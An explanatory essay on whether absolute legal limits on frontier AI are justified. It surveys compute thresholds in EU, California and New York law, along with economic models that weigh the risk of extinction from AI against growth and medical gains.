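# Can absolute limits on frontier AI development be justified?

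## What makes a limit on AI absolute?

An absolute limit on AI would be a legal restriction on developers that no economic benefit could justify relaxing. Supporters base their case on the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. They say a government may weigh jobs, medicines and growth against pollution or traffic deaths, but not against the survival of humanity. Critics reply that every policy carries some risk, that AI may save lives, or that nobody knows where to set the limit.

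The dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the frontier shifts as models improve. Developers train these systems by having computers adjust billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a very large body of examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

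American law repeatedly uses the figure of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). At roughly 10^15 operations per second, one modern AI chip would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and ten thousand chips running at full speed would take about four months. A California Legislature bill analysis includes an estimate that companies working at this scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

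### Weighing gains against risks

Governments often judge projects by cost-benefit analysis. Analysts estimate how much money each gain or loss is worth to the people it affects, then add up the gains and subtract the losses. Suppose a port extension costs 80 million dollars, brings shipping companies 100 million and costs local fishermen 5 million in lost catch. The net gain is 15 million dollars, so the project passes even though the fishermen end up worse off. Analysts put a monetary value on every loss, including a higher risk of death, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any loss.

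The standard way to evaluate a project with uncertain results is to calculate its expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Suppose a technology has a probability p of ending in disaster, with a loss L, and otherwise brings a gain B. Its expected value is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive whenever p is smaller than B/(B + L). If the loss is 999 times the gain, this standard makes any risk of disaster below one in a thousand acceptable. A larger loss lowers the acceptable risk, but never to zero as long as L is finite. Anyone who thinks that no gain could justify the risk must therefore deny that L is finite, deny that it can be measured on the same scale as B, or reject the expected value calculation altogether.

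### What a threshold measures, and what it does

A threshold is a value, fixed in advance, at which something changes. Its design involves three separate choices.

One choice in setting a limit is what to measure. A compute threshold is a specified amount of computing power. A capability threshold is a specified ability, as shown by tests or defined in law, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a specified level of estimated likelihood and severity for some harm. A risk ceiling is a risk threshold for catastrophe, set as a maximum probability per period or in total.

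Whether a limit is absolute also depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. A developer that crosses a trigger threshold may continue but takes on duties such as reporting or testing. The law forbids crossing a hard limit, and a developer can't get permission by paying a tax or fee.

An absolute threshold is a hard limit that no amount of economic benefit can justify crossing. A motorway speed limit is a prohibition, and so a hard limit, but it isn't absolute, because a transport ministry may raise it if the time drivers save seems worth the extra accidents. Similarly to an absolute threshold, the UN Convention against Torture doesn't allow a state to use even war to justify torture.

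Koessler and colleagues recommend different uses for thresholds based on compute, capability and risk. More training compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm, so compute is the least direct proxy for harm. But it is the easiest to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts. They recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and oppose using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Capabilities are a better proxy, and they would make these the main trigger for extra safety measures, including a pause. Risk estimates measure the right quantity but are still unreliable. For now, they suggest that regulators and companies use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. This involves choosing an acceptable level of risk, modelling the paths from a capability to harm, and finding the capability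 at which the risk would exceed that level.

Even then, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them. This advice reflects the state of risk measurement in 2024, and they would give risk estimates more weight if the estimates improved. They are not arguing that survival can be traded off against other benefits.

Their survey of other industries also shows when regulators can take benefits into account. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, many industries require operators to reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An operator cannot justify a risk above the upper limit by pointing to cheap electricity, but regulators commonly consider benefits earlier, when they choose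 the limit. A fully absolute threshold would have to exclude economic gain both when it is set and when it is applied.

### The thresholds in force

The compute thresholds in the main European and American instruments are all trigger thresholds. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes this "threshold-as-trigger" pattern as broadly established in advanced economies and criticises it for ignoring the compute that models use after training.

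| Instrument | Line | What crossing it brings | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notice to the government; reports on security and test results | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
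| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Similar duties, plus registration for large developers | Enacted; applies from January 1, 2027 |

European law allows companies to train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, subject to duties that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Restricting access can amount to banning a particular model, but officials choose whether to use this power, and the FLOP count alone does not trigger it.

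California's law counts compute from both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward its threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, sets out two tiers. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A California State Assembly committee analysis explains that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so the state does not dictate what level of safety the plan must reach.

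California explicitly counts the benefits of AI when setting limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advised the state to balance the technology's benefits against its material risks, and to include ways of changing both a threshold's value and the metric it uses. The legislature adopted the balancing principle in its findings and ordered a yearly review of what counts as a frontier model. The statute also addresses harms much smaller than extinction. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

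New York initially came closer to a prohibition. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill's broad obligations weren't specific enough. In March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the deployment ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current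 disclosure statement, but they can comply by filing the statement and paying their share of the office's costs.

The abandoned clause would have been a hard limit but not an absolute one. Compute helped determine which developers it covered, but the ban itself depended on whether a risk was "unreasonable", a judgment that can include weighing the model's benefits.

Registration in New York opened in November 2026, and Illinois's frontier AI law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The state laws face some legal uncertainty because a December 2025 federal executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains.

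European law bans some AI practices outright, but it does not ban models for their size or general ability. Article 5 of the AI Act, for example, forbids certain forms of social scoring, however little compute the system needed. An amendment in July 2026 raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records that the additions cover "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and that they became applicable on December 2. Some Article 5 bans have exceptions. Police may use real-time facial recognition in public places for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. So a legislature can forbid a use of AI outright and still let competing interests shape the ban.

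A limit on frontier development would have to be broader, forbidding anyone to build a system of a certain power at all. Toh and Jain (2026) propose such a limit in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Under their proposal, nobody should build or deploy a system above the "Capability Boundary" under any access arrangement, whereas developers who set their own capability thresholds are expected to strengthen security and deployment controls when a system crosses them.

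### The argument for an absolute threshold

The case for such a limit has four premises:

1. Some risks to humanity's survival may not be traded for economic gain, however large.
2. Frontier AI development past a certain point creates a risk of this kind.
3. A line in compute or capability tracks that point closely enough to serve as a legal limit.
4. A ban at that line can work.

If all four hold, governments should prohibit development past the line, and no forecast of economic benefit gives them a reason to lift the prohibition.

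Premise 1 makes the threshold absolute. Someone who rejects it can still favour a ban because the expected losses exceed the expected gains, but must be willing to reconsider when the estimates change. Economists test the premise by asking what cost-benefit analysis recommends if extinction risk can be exchanged for growth, and when a good should have no price. Ethicists ask whether gambling with humanity's survival is wrong whatever the gain. Another question is whether the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against serious harm before the science is certain, requires a fixed limit. Stopping AI may also carry dangers of its own, and if every available choice involves some risk to survival, a rule against accepting any such risk forbids all of them.

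Premise 2 is partly a factual claim about AI, but what it claims also depends on how much risk a limit could allow. A one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction presumably does not call for a ban, and a one-in-ten chance might. Uncertainty about where danger begins limits how confidently anyone can assert the premise.

The same uncertainty affects premise 3, since a legislature must pick a figure without knowing the danger point. It must also choose whether to limit compute or capability. Koessler and colleagues advise using compute only as a filter, which counts against a ban at a FLOP figure but leaves open a compute limit set low enough to allow for compute being a poor proxy.

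Premise 4 depends on which limits governments can write into laws and treaties and enforce, and on how companies and states behave when a rival might gain by breaking them. If one country stops and another builds the system anyway, the ban may delay the danger without removing it.

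## What does cost-benefit analysis say if extinction risk can be traded for growth?

Standard cost-benefit analysis conflicts with the first premise of the case for an absolute threshold. It assigns human survival a high but finite value, so a large enough benefit can justify some risk of extinction. The acceptable risk depends heavily on the kind of benefit. Under common assumptions, extra wealth justifies a risk of a few percent, while much longer lives can justify far more.

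### The price of survival

Economists start from the risks people take in ordinary life. The value of a statistical life is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk values a statistical life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use when they write safety rules. This value describes choices about small risks and doesn't imply that anyone would accept $10 million in exchange for certain death.

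The Stanford economist Jones (2023) used such values in *The A.I. Dilemma* to ask how long a society should run a technology that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In its simplest model, a planner chooses how many years, T, to run advanced AI. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT). Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. Survivors then consume c for ever.

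The planner wants to maximise expected utility, a measure of how well off people are:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The number γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer.

Another year of AI raises consumption by g but adds a chance δ of extinction. The planner should stop when v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Population drops out because everyone shares both the gain and the risk. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000, which is $10 million spread over 40 remaining years. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, so v is currently about 6.

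Jones then assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, about five times the historical American rate, and picks a yearly extinction risk of 1% purely for illustration. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, so the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Log c has to increase by 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption, before v reaches 10 and the planner stops. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is 33%. With γ = 2, v rises in proportion to consumption and reaches 10 once people are 57% richer. The planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk. With γ = 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% risk.

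If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility. At 10% growth, any yearly risk above about 1.7% leads to the same result.

### Why wealth justifies so little risk

When γ is above 1, utility cannot exceed a ceiling, ū, however much people consume. With γ = 2 and Jones's value of life, the average American today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7. If incomes would otherwise stay at today's level, gambling a certain 6 for a chance at 7 would be worthwhile only if the risk of death were below one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide about half of that gain anyway, after discounting, so the acceptable risk falls to about 7%.

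A fuller version of the model works this way. The planner faces a single risk of extinction when AI arrives and compares the result with a world that grows at 2% a year without it. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
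| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1.

The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years add value despite the ceiling on utility, because the ceiling applies to each year of life separately. A lower risk of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, since both are risks of death. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%.

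Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much stricter result. They model "transformative AI", which can do every economically valuable task better than people and eventually takes control of the economy. In their central case, γ is 2, people discount the future at 3% a year, and AI raises growth to 30%. A representative person then prefers not to build it if the immediate risk of extinction is above about one in 100,000. If extinction is certain to follow later, she builds only if it is at least 379 years away. If the danger keeps rising as the economy grows, she never builds. With logarithmic utility, she would accept an immediate risk of 45%.

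Most of the gap between one in 100,000 and Jones's 7% comes from the value assigned to life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results are consistent with initial consumption about 47,000 times that level. With γ = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. Putting Jones's value into their formula raises the acceptable risk to about 8%, so their figure of one in 100,000 is weak support for such a strict limit. Their finding that people may be better off not building the technology doesn't depend on that figure, since the same result holds in Jones's model for risks above a few percent.

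### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built and asks how much making it safer is worth. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which the risk might materialise, this comes to 5–10% of income annually.

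The right amount to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's central case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the other inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it.

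For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Jones's central estimates all exclude the welfare of future generations.

Limiting AI is another way to gain safety, in this case by giving up growth. These figures suggest that giving up a lot of growth could be worthwhile even for a 1% risk. But the planner stops spending once another dollar spent on safety is worth less than a dollar of consumption, and in the central case two-thirds of the risk remains at that point.

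### Could the expected loss be infinite?

The economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change in 2009, argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when the size of a possible catastrophe is deeply uncertain. He called this result a "dismal theorem".

Suppose a disaster of size y divides everyone's consumption by e^y. With the utility function above, an extra dollar then becomes e^(γy) times as valuable. If the probability of a disaster falls slowly with its size, say in proportion to 1/y⁴, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected value of a dollar saved for the future is infinite. Weitzman argued that such "fat tails" arise naturally when people have too little data to know how widely outcomes vary. If so, society should give up almost any amount of present consumption to make the future slightly safer.

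William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be fat, and utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero. In Jones's models, extinction reduces utility to zero and no further, so each person can lose at most the value of their remaining life. This makes the expected loss finite however uncertain the danger is. Weitzman recognised that a cap on losses has this effect, but the answer then depends heavily on where the cap is.

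The theorem could support an absolute threshold for someone who thinks the loss from extinction has no upper bound. That is an ethical claim about how bad extinction would be, and uncertainty alone doesn't establish it.

### The cost of delay

A limit on AI would also lead to deaths if it delayed medicines that AI could have discovered. This point is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's case for building superintelligence fairly soon, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day and compares the decision to risky heart surgery, which may kill a patient who would die of the disease without it.

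The simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI-designed medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the risk that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33%.

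Bostrom's more useful models allow people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. About 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting, before they can benefit, so waiting is worthwhile only while it cuts the risk by roughly that much per year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and just over nine years when it starts at 50%.

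Other versions discount future years, assume that life after superintelligence is twice as good, and give extra years slightly less value as lives get longer. With the same rate of safety progress and a starting risk of 20% or more, the best choice in these versions is still to launch when the risk that everyone dies is roughly 20%. Under some combinations of assumptions, it is best never to launch, for example when the risk is 80% or more and research can't reduce it.

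Bostrom thinks a pause would do the most good after a dangerous system exists but before its full deployment, because researchers could then test the system itself. In his models, the best pause at that stage often lasts months or a few years. This counts against a limit that stops training much earlier. Bostrom also says a pause could backfire if work moved into secret or military programmes, if better chips piled up and caused a sudden jump when the pause ended, or if a temporary ban became permanent. He doesn't claim that his models justify any particular policy.

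In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One critic in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepted the arithmetic but said the paper assumed away nearly all the moral and practical problems. In reply, a defender of the paper acknowledged that its perspective, which counts only people who already exist, might not be the correct one overall.

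### Does slower growth reduce the risk?

Bostrom's calculation concerns the deaths of individuals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower technological progress can also make extinction more likely.

They work with the hazard rate, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next period, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose each level of technology has its own hazard rate. Nuclear weapons raise it, for example, and vaccines lower it. The total risk then depends on how long the world spends at each level. If a dangerous stage has a hazard rate of 0.2% a year and lasts a century, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises to about 90%.

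Wealth can also reduce extinction risk, because as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they become more willing to pay for safety. Risk may rise at first and later fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Faster growth brings the safer period forward. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high" (abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth*, 2025).

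This argument is weaker against a limit aimed at AI. The 2024 result concerns faster technological progress across all sectors, whereas a government could limit frontier AI without limiting vaccine research. The danger from AI may also come from building a new system rather than from the years spent living with existing ones, and building it sooner doesn't reduce that danger. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the paper accepts that permanent stagnation can lower such "transition risk" by avoiding advanced experiments altogether. It adds that faster growth raises the risk if experiments become disproportionately more dangerous when they happen in quick succession.

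Readers raised two further objections to a 2020 version of the argument. Carl Shulman, in a comment relayed on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that it treats policy on existential risk as a single decision made by the whole world. If competition between states causes much of the danger, getting richer may not lead them to choose safety. Another reader, commenting on a copy of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, suggested that the hazard rate would fall towards zero if growth stopped, since nobody would be inventing new dangers. That seems too optimistic while nuclear weapons exist, but the argument does need existing technology to stay dangerous, because otherwise a pause would not reduce the chance of survival.

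### How much do future generations matter?

The weight given to future people changes Bostrom's answer more than almost any other assumption. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would weigh delay against the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, rather than against the 2.5% of people who die each year. If that risk is 0.1%, and AI risk again starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years instead of eight months. By then the risk from AI would be just under 1%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses a related model to suggest that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who value only their own survival should accept more.

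Jones's results show that concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too and, with a fixed birth rate, the population would be larger.

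The 91% figure applies only if the choice is between AI now and AI never. A patient planner who could wait 30 years for a safer system would lose only a small part of the future benefits, so the figure isn't a good argument against a temporary limit. Jones points out that delay may be best as long as the risk can be lowered. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses, and according to an August 2025 correction, a pause is optimal in some cases.

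Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, since it also prevents all future lives. Counting those lives would lower the acceptable risk.

The medical benefits of AI matter just as much for policy. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With γ = 2, both figures are above the acceptable level of risk if AI's only benefit is 10% growth, but well below it if AI also halves the death rate.

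### A strict limit that can still move

Cost-benefit analysis can support a prohibition. In Jones's model, a planner with γ = 2 stops AI development after four and a half years if the yearly extinction risk is 1%, and never starts it if the risk is 2%. A government that accepted these numbers could reasonably forbid development past the stopping point, although a tax might sometimes achieve the same result.

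Such a limit would have to change with the evidence. If there were good reason to expect AI to halve the death rate, the acceptable risk could rise from 4.9% to 29%. Safety research that reduced the danger could justify lifting the ban. Economic growth from other sources would lower the risk worth accepting for further gains, because richer people place a higher value on each year of life.

One result comes close to an absolute threshold. With γ = 2 and no medical gains, even infinite consumption can't justify a one-off extinction risk above about 7%. More wealth can't raise this limit, even though the analysis allows survival to be traded for other goods. Longer lives can raise it, however, and a large enough gain could still justify any risk below 7%. Ruling out those trades too would require an argument that survival should not be traded for other goods at all.

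## When do economists treat a good as having no price?

Economists and lawyers recognise several reasons for not pricing a good in the ordinary way. The good may have no substitute, or money may be unable to make up for its loss. Some economists want governments to protect certain resources unless the cost is extreme. The law also forbids some sales even when buyer and seller both want them. Applied to human survival, these ideas support strict protection more readily than an absolute limit.

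### Losses that money can't make good

Cost-benefit analysis draws on a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change improves the economy if the winners could pay the losers enough to leave nobody worse off and somebody better off. A port extension that earns shipping companies more than it costs fishermen passes the test even if the companies never pay the fishermen anything.

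Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. The philosopher Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, found the same difficulty in a single death. If a project will kill someone at once, and the victim can leave nothing to heirs, no finite sum can compensate the victim, because money is useless to the dead. Taken literally, a compensation test would then count against every project that kills someone, even one that spares millions of people great suffering, a conclusion Broome thought plainly wrong.

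The usual reply goes back to the economist E. J. Mishan. Government projects rarely kill people who can be identified beforehand. They slightly raise the risk of death for many people, who will accept modest sums in return. Economists base the value of a statistical life on such choices.

Broome argued that this reply exploits people's ignorance. Suppose a computer lists everyone a project will kill, and the list is sealed in a box. While the box stays shut, people accept small payments and the project passes. If someone opens it, the people on the list refuse any sum and the project fails, although it would kill the same people either way. Mishan's method also favours a project that will kill a thousand unknown people over one that will kill a single known person. And if people ignore a risk of one in ten million, a country of 50 million could kill five people at random and record no cost.

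Extinction risk differs from these cases because a developer who imposes a one-in-1,000 risk of extinction doesn't know whether anyone will die, whereas Broome's government knows that someone will but not who. If eight billion people each faced a separate risk of that size, about eight million would die, but a single shared risk has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody. People who accept money for a shared risk are betting on an outcome that may be unknown to everyone. That weakens the charge of exploiting their ignorance but doesn't remove it, since Broome doubted that it matters whether anyone could remove the ignorance. The payments also wouldn't compensate anyone if the catastrophe happened.

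Small payments for small risks also say little about large ones. A later lecture by Broome (2022), *How to value a person’s life*, explains that the compensation people need rises faster than the risk, because they become less likely to live to spend it. In Jones's example with γ = 2, where utility is 6 today and can't exceed 7, someone who accepts a risk p of death needs consumption to rise to c times its present level, where

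(1 − p)(7 − 1/c) = 6.

A 1% risk requires about 6% more consumption, whereas a 10% risk requires consumption to triple.

Broome thinks money is a poor measure of the value of life and death, but he doesn't conclude that life has infinite value. Similarly, if no number of roses could compensate someone for a day of rain, nobody would infer that fine weather is infinitely valuable, only that roses are a poor measure of its value.

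Broome (2024) also rejects the claim that economists can price small risks without putting a value on life itself. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, he argues that a risk is bad only because of what might happen. Under expected utility theory, a one-in-10,000 chance of death is exactly one ten-thousandth as bad as death. By the same reasoning, anyone who puts a finite value on a small risk of extinction has put a finite value on extinction.

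The compensation test therefore can't justify an absolute threshold. If a project passes and the compensation is actually paid, nobody is left worse off. A project that fails may still do more good than harm, and the test doesn't settle whether it does. Tibor Scitovsky also showed in 1941 that the Kaldor-Hicks version of the test can rank one state of the economy both above and below another. The possibility of extinction does, however, rule out defending the risk on the grounds that the winners could always compensate the losers.

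### Survival has no substitute

Economists disagree about whether future generations need any particular resource. Supporters of "weak sustainability" hold that a society may use up its natural resources if it builds enough machines, knowledge and institutions to replace them. Robert Solow, the view's best-known defender, wrote that "we do not owe the future any particular thing". Supporters of "strong sustainability" reply that some parts of nature have no replacement. They call those that humanity needs to exist "critical natural capital". Fresh water and a stable climate are common examples.

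*On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital* (DesRoches, 2020) stresses that whether a resource has substitutes depends on the time, the place and the available technology. If chemists invented a molecule that did everything water does for the body, water would no longer be critical.

Survival can't have a substitute in this sense, because a substitute for water is useful only if it keeps people alive. But a ban on training AI models above 10^26 FLOP could have one, if some other safeguard protected people equally well. The argument therefore gives a reason to protect survival, but only an indirect reason to keep any particular limit, since another safeguard could replace it.

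Some ecological economists assign infinite value to critical natural capital once it falls below a threshold. DesRoches, drawing on earlier critics, explains why this gives poor advice. Suppose the ozone layer has a 95% chance of being destroyed if we do nothing and a 1% chance if we intervene. If the loss is infinite, both options have an expected value of minus infinity, so the calculation gives no reason to intervene. It also makes every breach of a boundary equally bad. If the safe limit for carbon dioxide is 350 parts per million, 351 would be as bad as 551. A government that used this method for AI would see no benefit in cutting the risk of extinction from 20% to 1%.

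DesRoches proposes "relative" infinite value instead. Suppose outcome B is better than A, and A is better than Z. Someone values B infinitely relative to A if they find any gamble between B and Z at least as good as getting A for certain, however small the chance of B. This drops the standard axiom of continuity, which requires some gamble between B and Z to be exactly as good as A.

Someone who expects to save half of the ozone layer, for example, might refuse any gamble to save the whole layer that risked losing all of it. Ordinary trade-offs remain possible when the worst outcome isn't at stake, so the same person might accept a gamble between saving the whole layer and saving a quarter. They would also prefer a 1% chance of total loss to a 95% chance.

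If extinction replaces total loss, the result has the form of an absolute threshold. No increase in wealth can justify any added chance of extinction, but people can still trade wealth against lesser harms. DesRoches's model shows how someone could hold such a preference without multiplying probabilities by infinity, but not that they should hold it.

The fact that a good has no substitute doesn't show that it has no price either. Nothing can replace a person's own life, yet people drive to work and accept dangerous jobs for higher pay. People can trade small changes in the risk of losing a good even if nothing could replace it once lost.

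### Protection unless the cost is too high

The economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a more practical rule, the safe minimum standard, for resources that people might destroy permanently. Under this rule, a government keeps a species out of the "critical zone", where its numbers or habitat are so low that it may not recover.

Bishop and Scott give three premises for the rule in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*: irreversible damage may cause very large losses, nobody knows whether it will, and economic analysis should take account of fairness to later generations. All three apply to AI at least as well as to endangered plants.

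Much of the later literature on the safe minimum standard follows the version in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (Bishop 1978), which calls for avoiding extinction "unless the social costs are unacceptably large". Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a species is worth saving only if the benefits exceed the cost. One 1996 estimate, using fairly generous assumptions, put the value of an additional species for drug research at about $33,000, far less than the value of many building projects. Under the safe minimum standard, the government protects the species by default, even if the cost exceeds the measured benefits, unless that cost is excessive.

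The words "unacceptably large" keep the rule from being absolute. Bishop and Scott call it a "soft constraint" and suspect that most of its supporters could imagine cases in which society should let a species die out. Two other supporters, Alan Randall and Michael Farmer, wanted to exempt biodiversity from routine trade-offs but denied that it should override everything else. They would require a serious and searching decision process before a government relaxed the standard.

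A safe minimum standard for AI would similarly forbid systems that might bring humanity into a critical zone. The government would lift the ban only if the losses it caused became intolerable. Bostrom's argument about delayed medicines could be a reason to lift it.

For Bishop, whether a cost is excessive depends on how much one generation should give up for another. The exception is harder to apply to AI than to a rare plant because human extinction would kill the present generation as well as prevent later ones. People alive now therefore have their own reasons to bear a high cost.

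Early supporters also tried to derive the standard from game theory, by choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Ready and Bishop, in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, found that this fails, because an equally plausible version of the game leads to choosing extinction. AI raises a similar problem, because the method leads to a ban if the worst case is a system that kills everyone, but to development if the worst case is a plague that only advanced AI could have stopped.

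### Goods that nobody may sell

Law offers another way to take a good off the market. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish three kinds of protection for an entitlement, such as the right to own a house or breathe clean air:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, someone may take or destroy it by paying an amount that the state sets.
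- Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not sell it, even to a willing buyer.

The same good can fall under all three. A homeowner can refuse a private offer, but must accept the official price if the government takes the house to build a road. The law may also refuse to recognise a sale that the owner made while drunk.

If everyone had a right not to face extinction risk from AI, a property rule would require a developer to get the agreement of eight billion people, any of whom could refuse. A liability rule would instead require the developer to pay damages afterward, which would be useless because no courts or claimants would remain.

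The state could charge for the risk in advance instead. At Jones's figure of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk of death, the charge for the American population alone would be about $34 trillion, more than the country's annual GDP. No company could pay that, so the charge would work as a ban. But for a risk of one in 100,000, the charge would be about $34 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. A liability rule would therefore let companies pay to take small risks that an absolute threshold would forbid.

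An inalienability rule would stop developers from buying permission at any price. One reason for such rules, according to Calabresi and Melamed, is that a society may consider a good essential regardless of what individuals want. Another is that a sale can harm people who took no part in it. A developer and a willing customer who agree to run an extinction risk also impose it on everyone else.

Buying consent from each person separately wouldn't solve this. If most people have already sold their consent, one person's refusal protects nobody unless it can stop the project, so everyone has a reason to take the money. People who don't yet exist can't take part at all. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, points out in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that they can't vote, bargain, buy insurance, sue for damages or pay the present generation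 to protect them. He calls this a missing market for survival.

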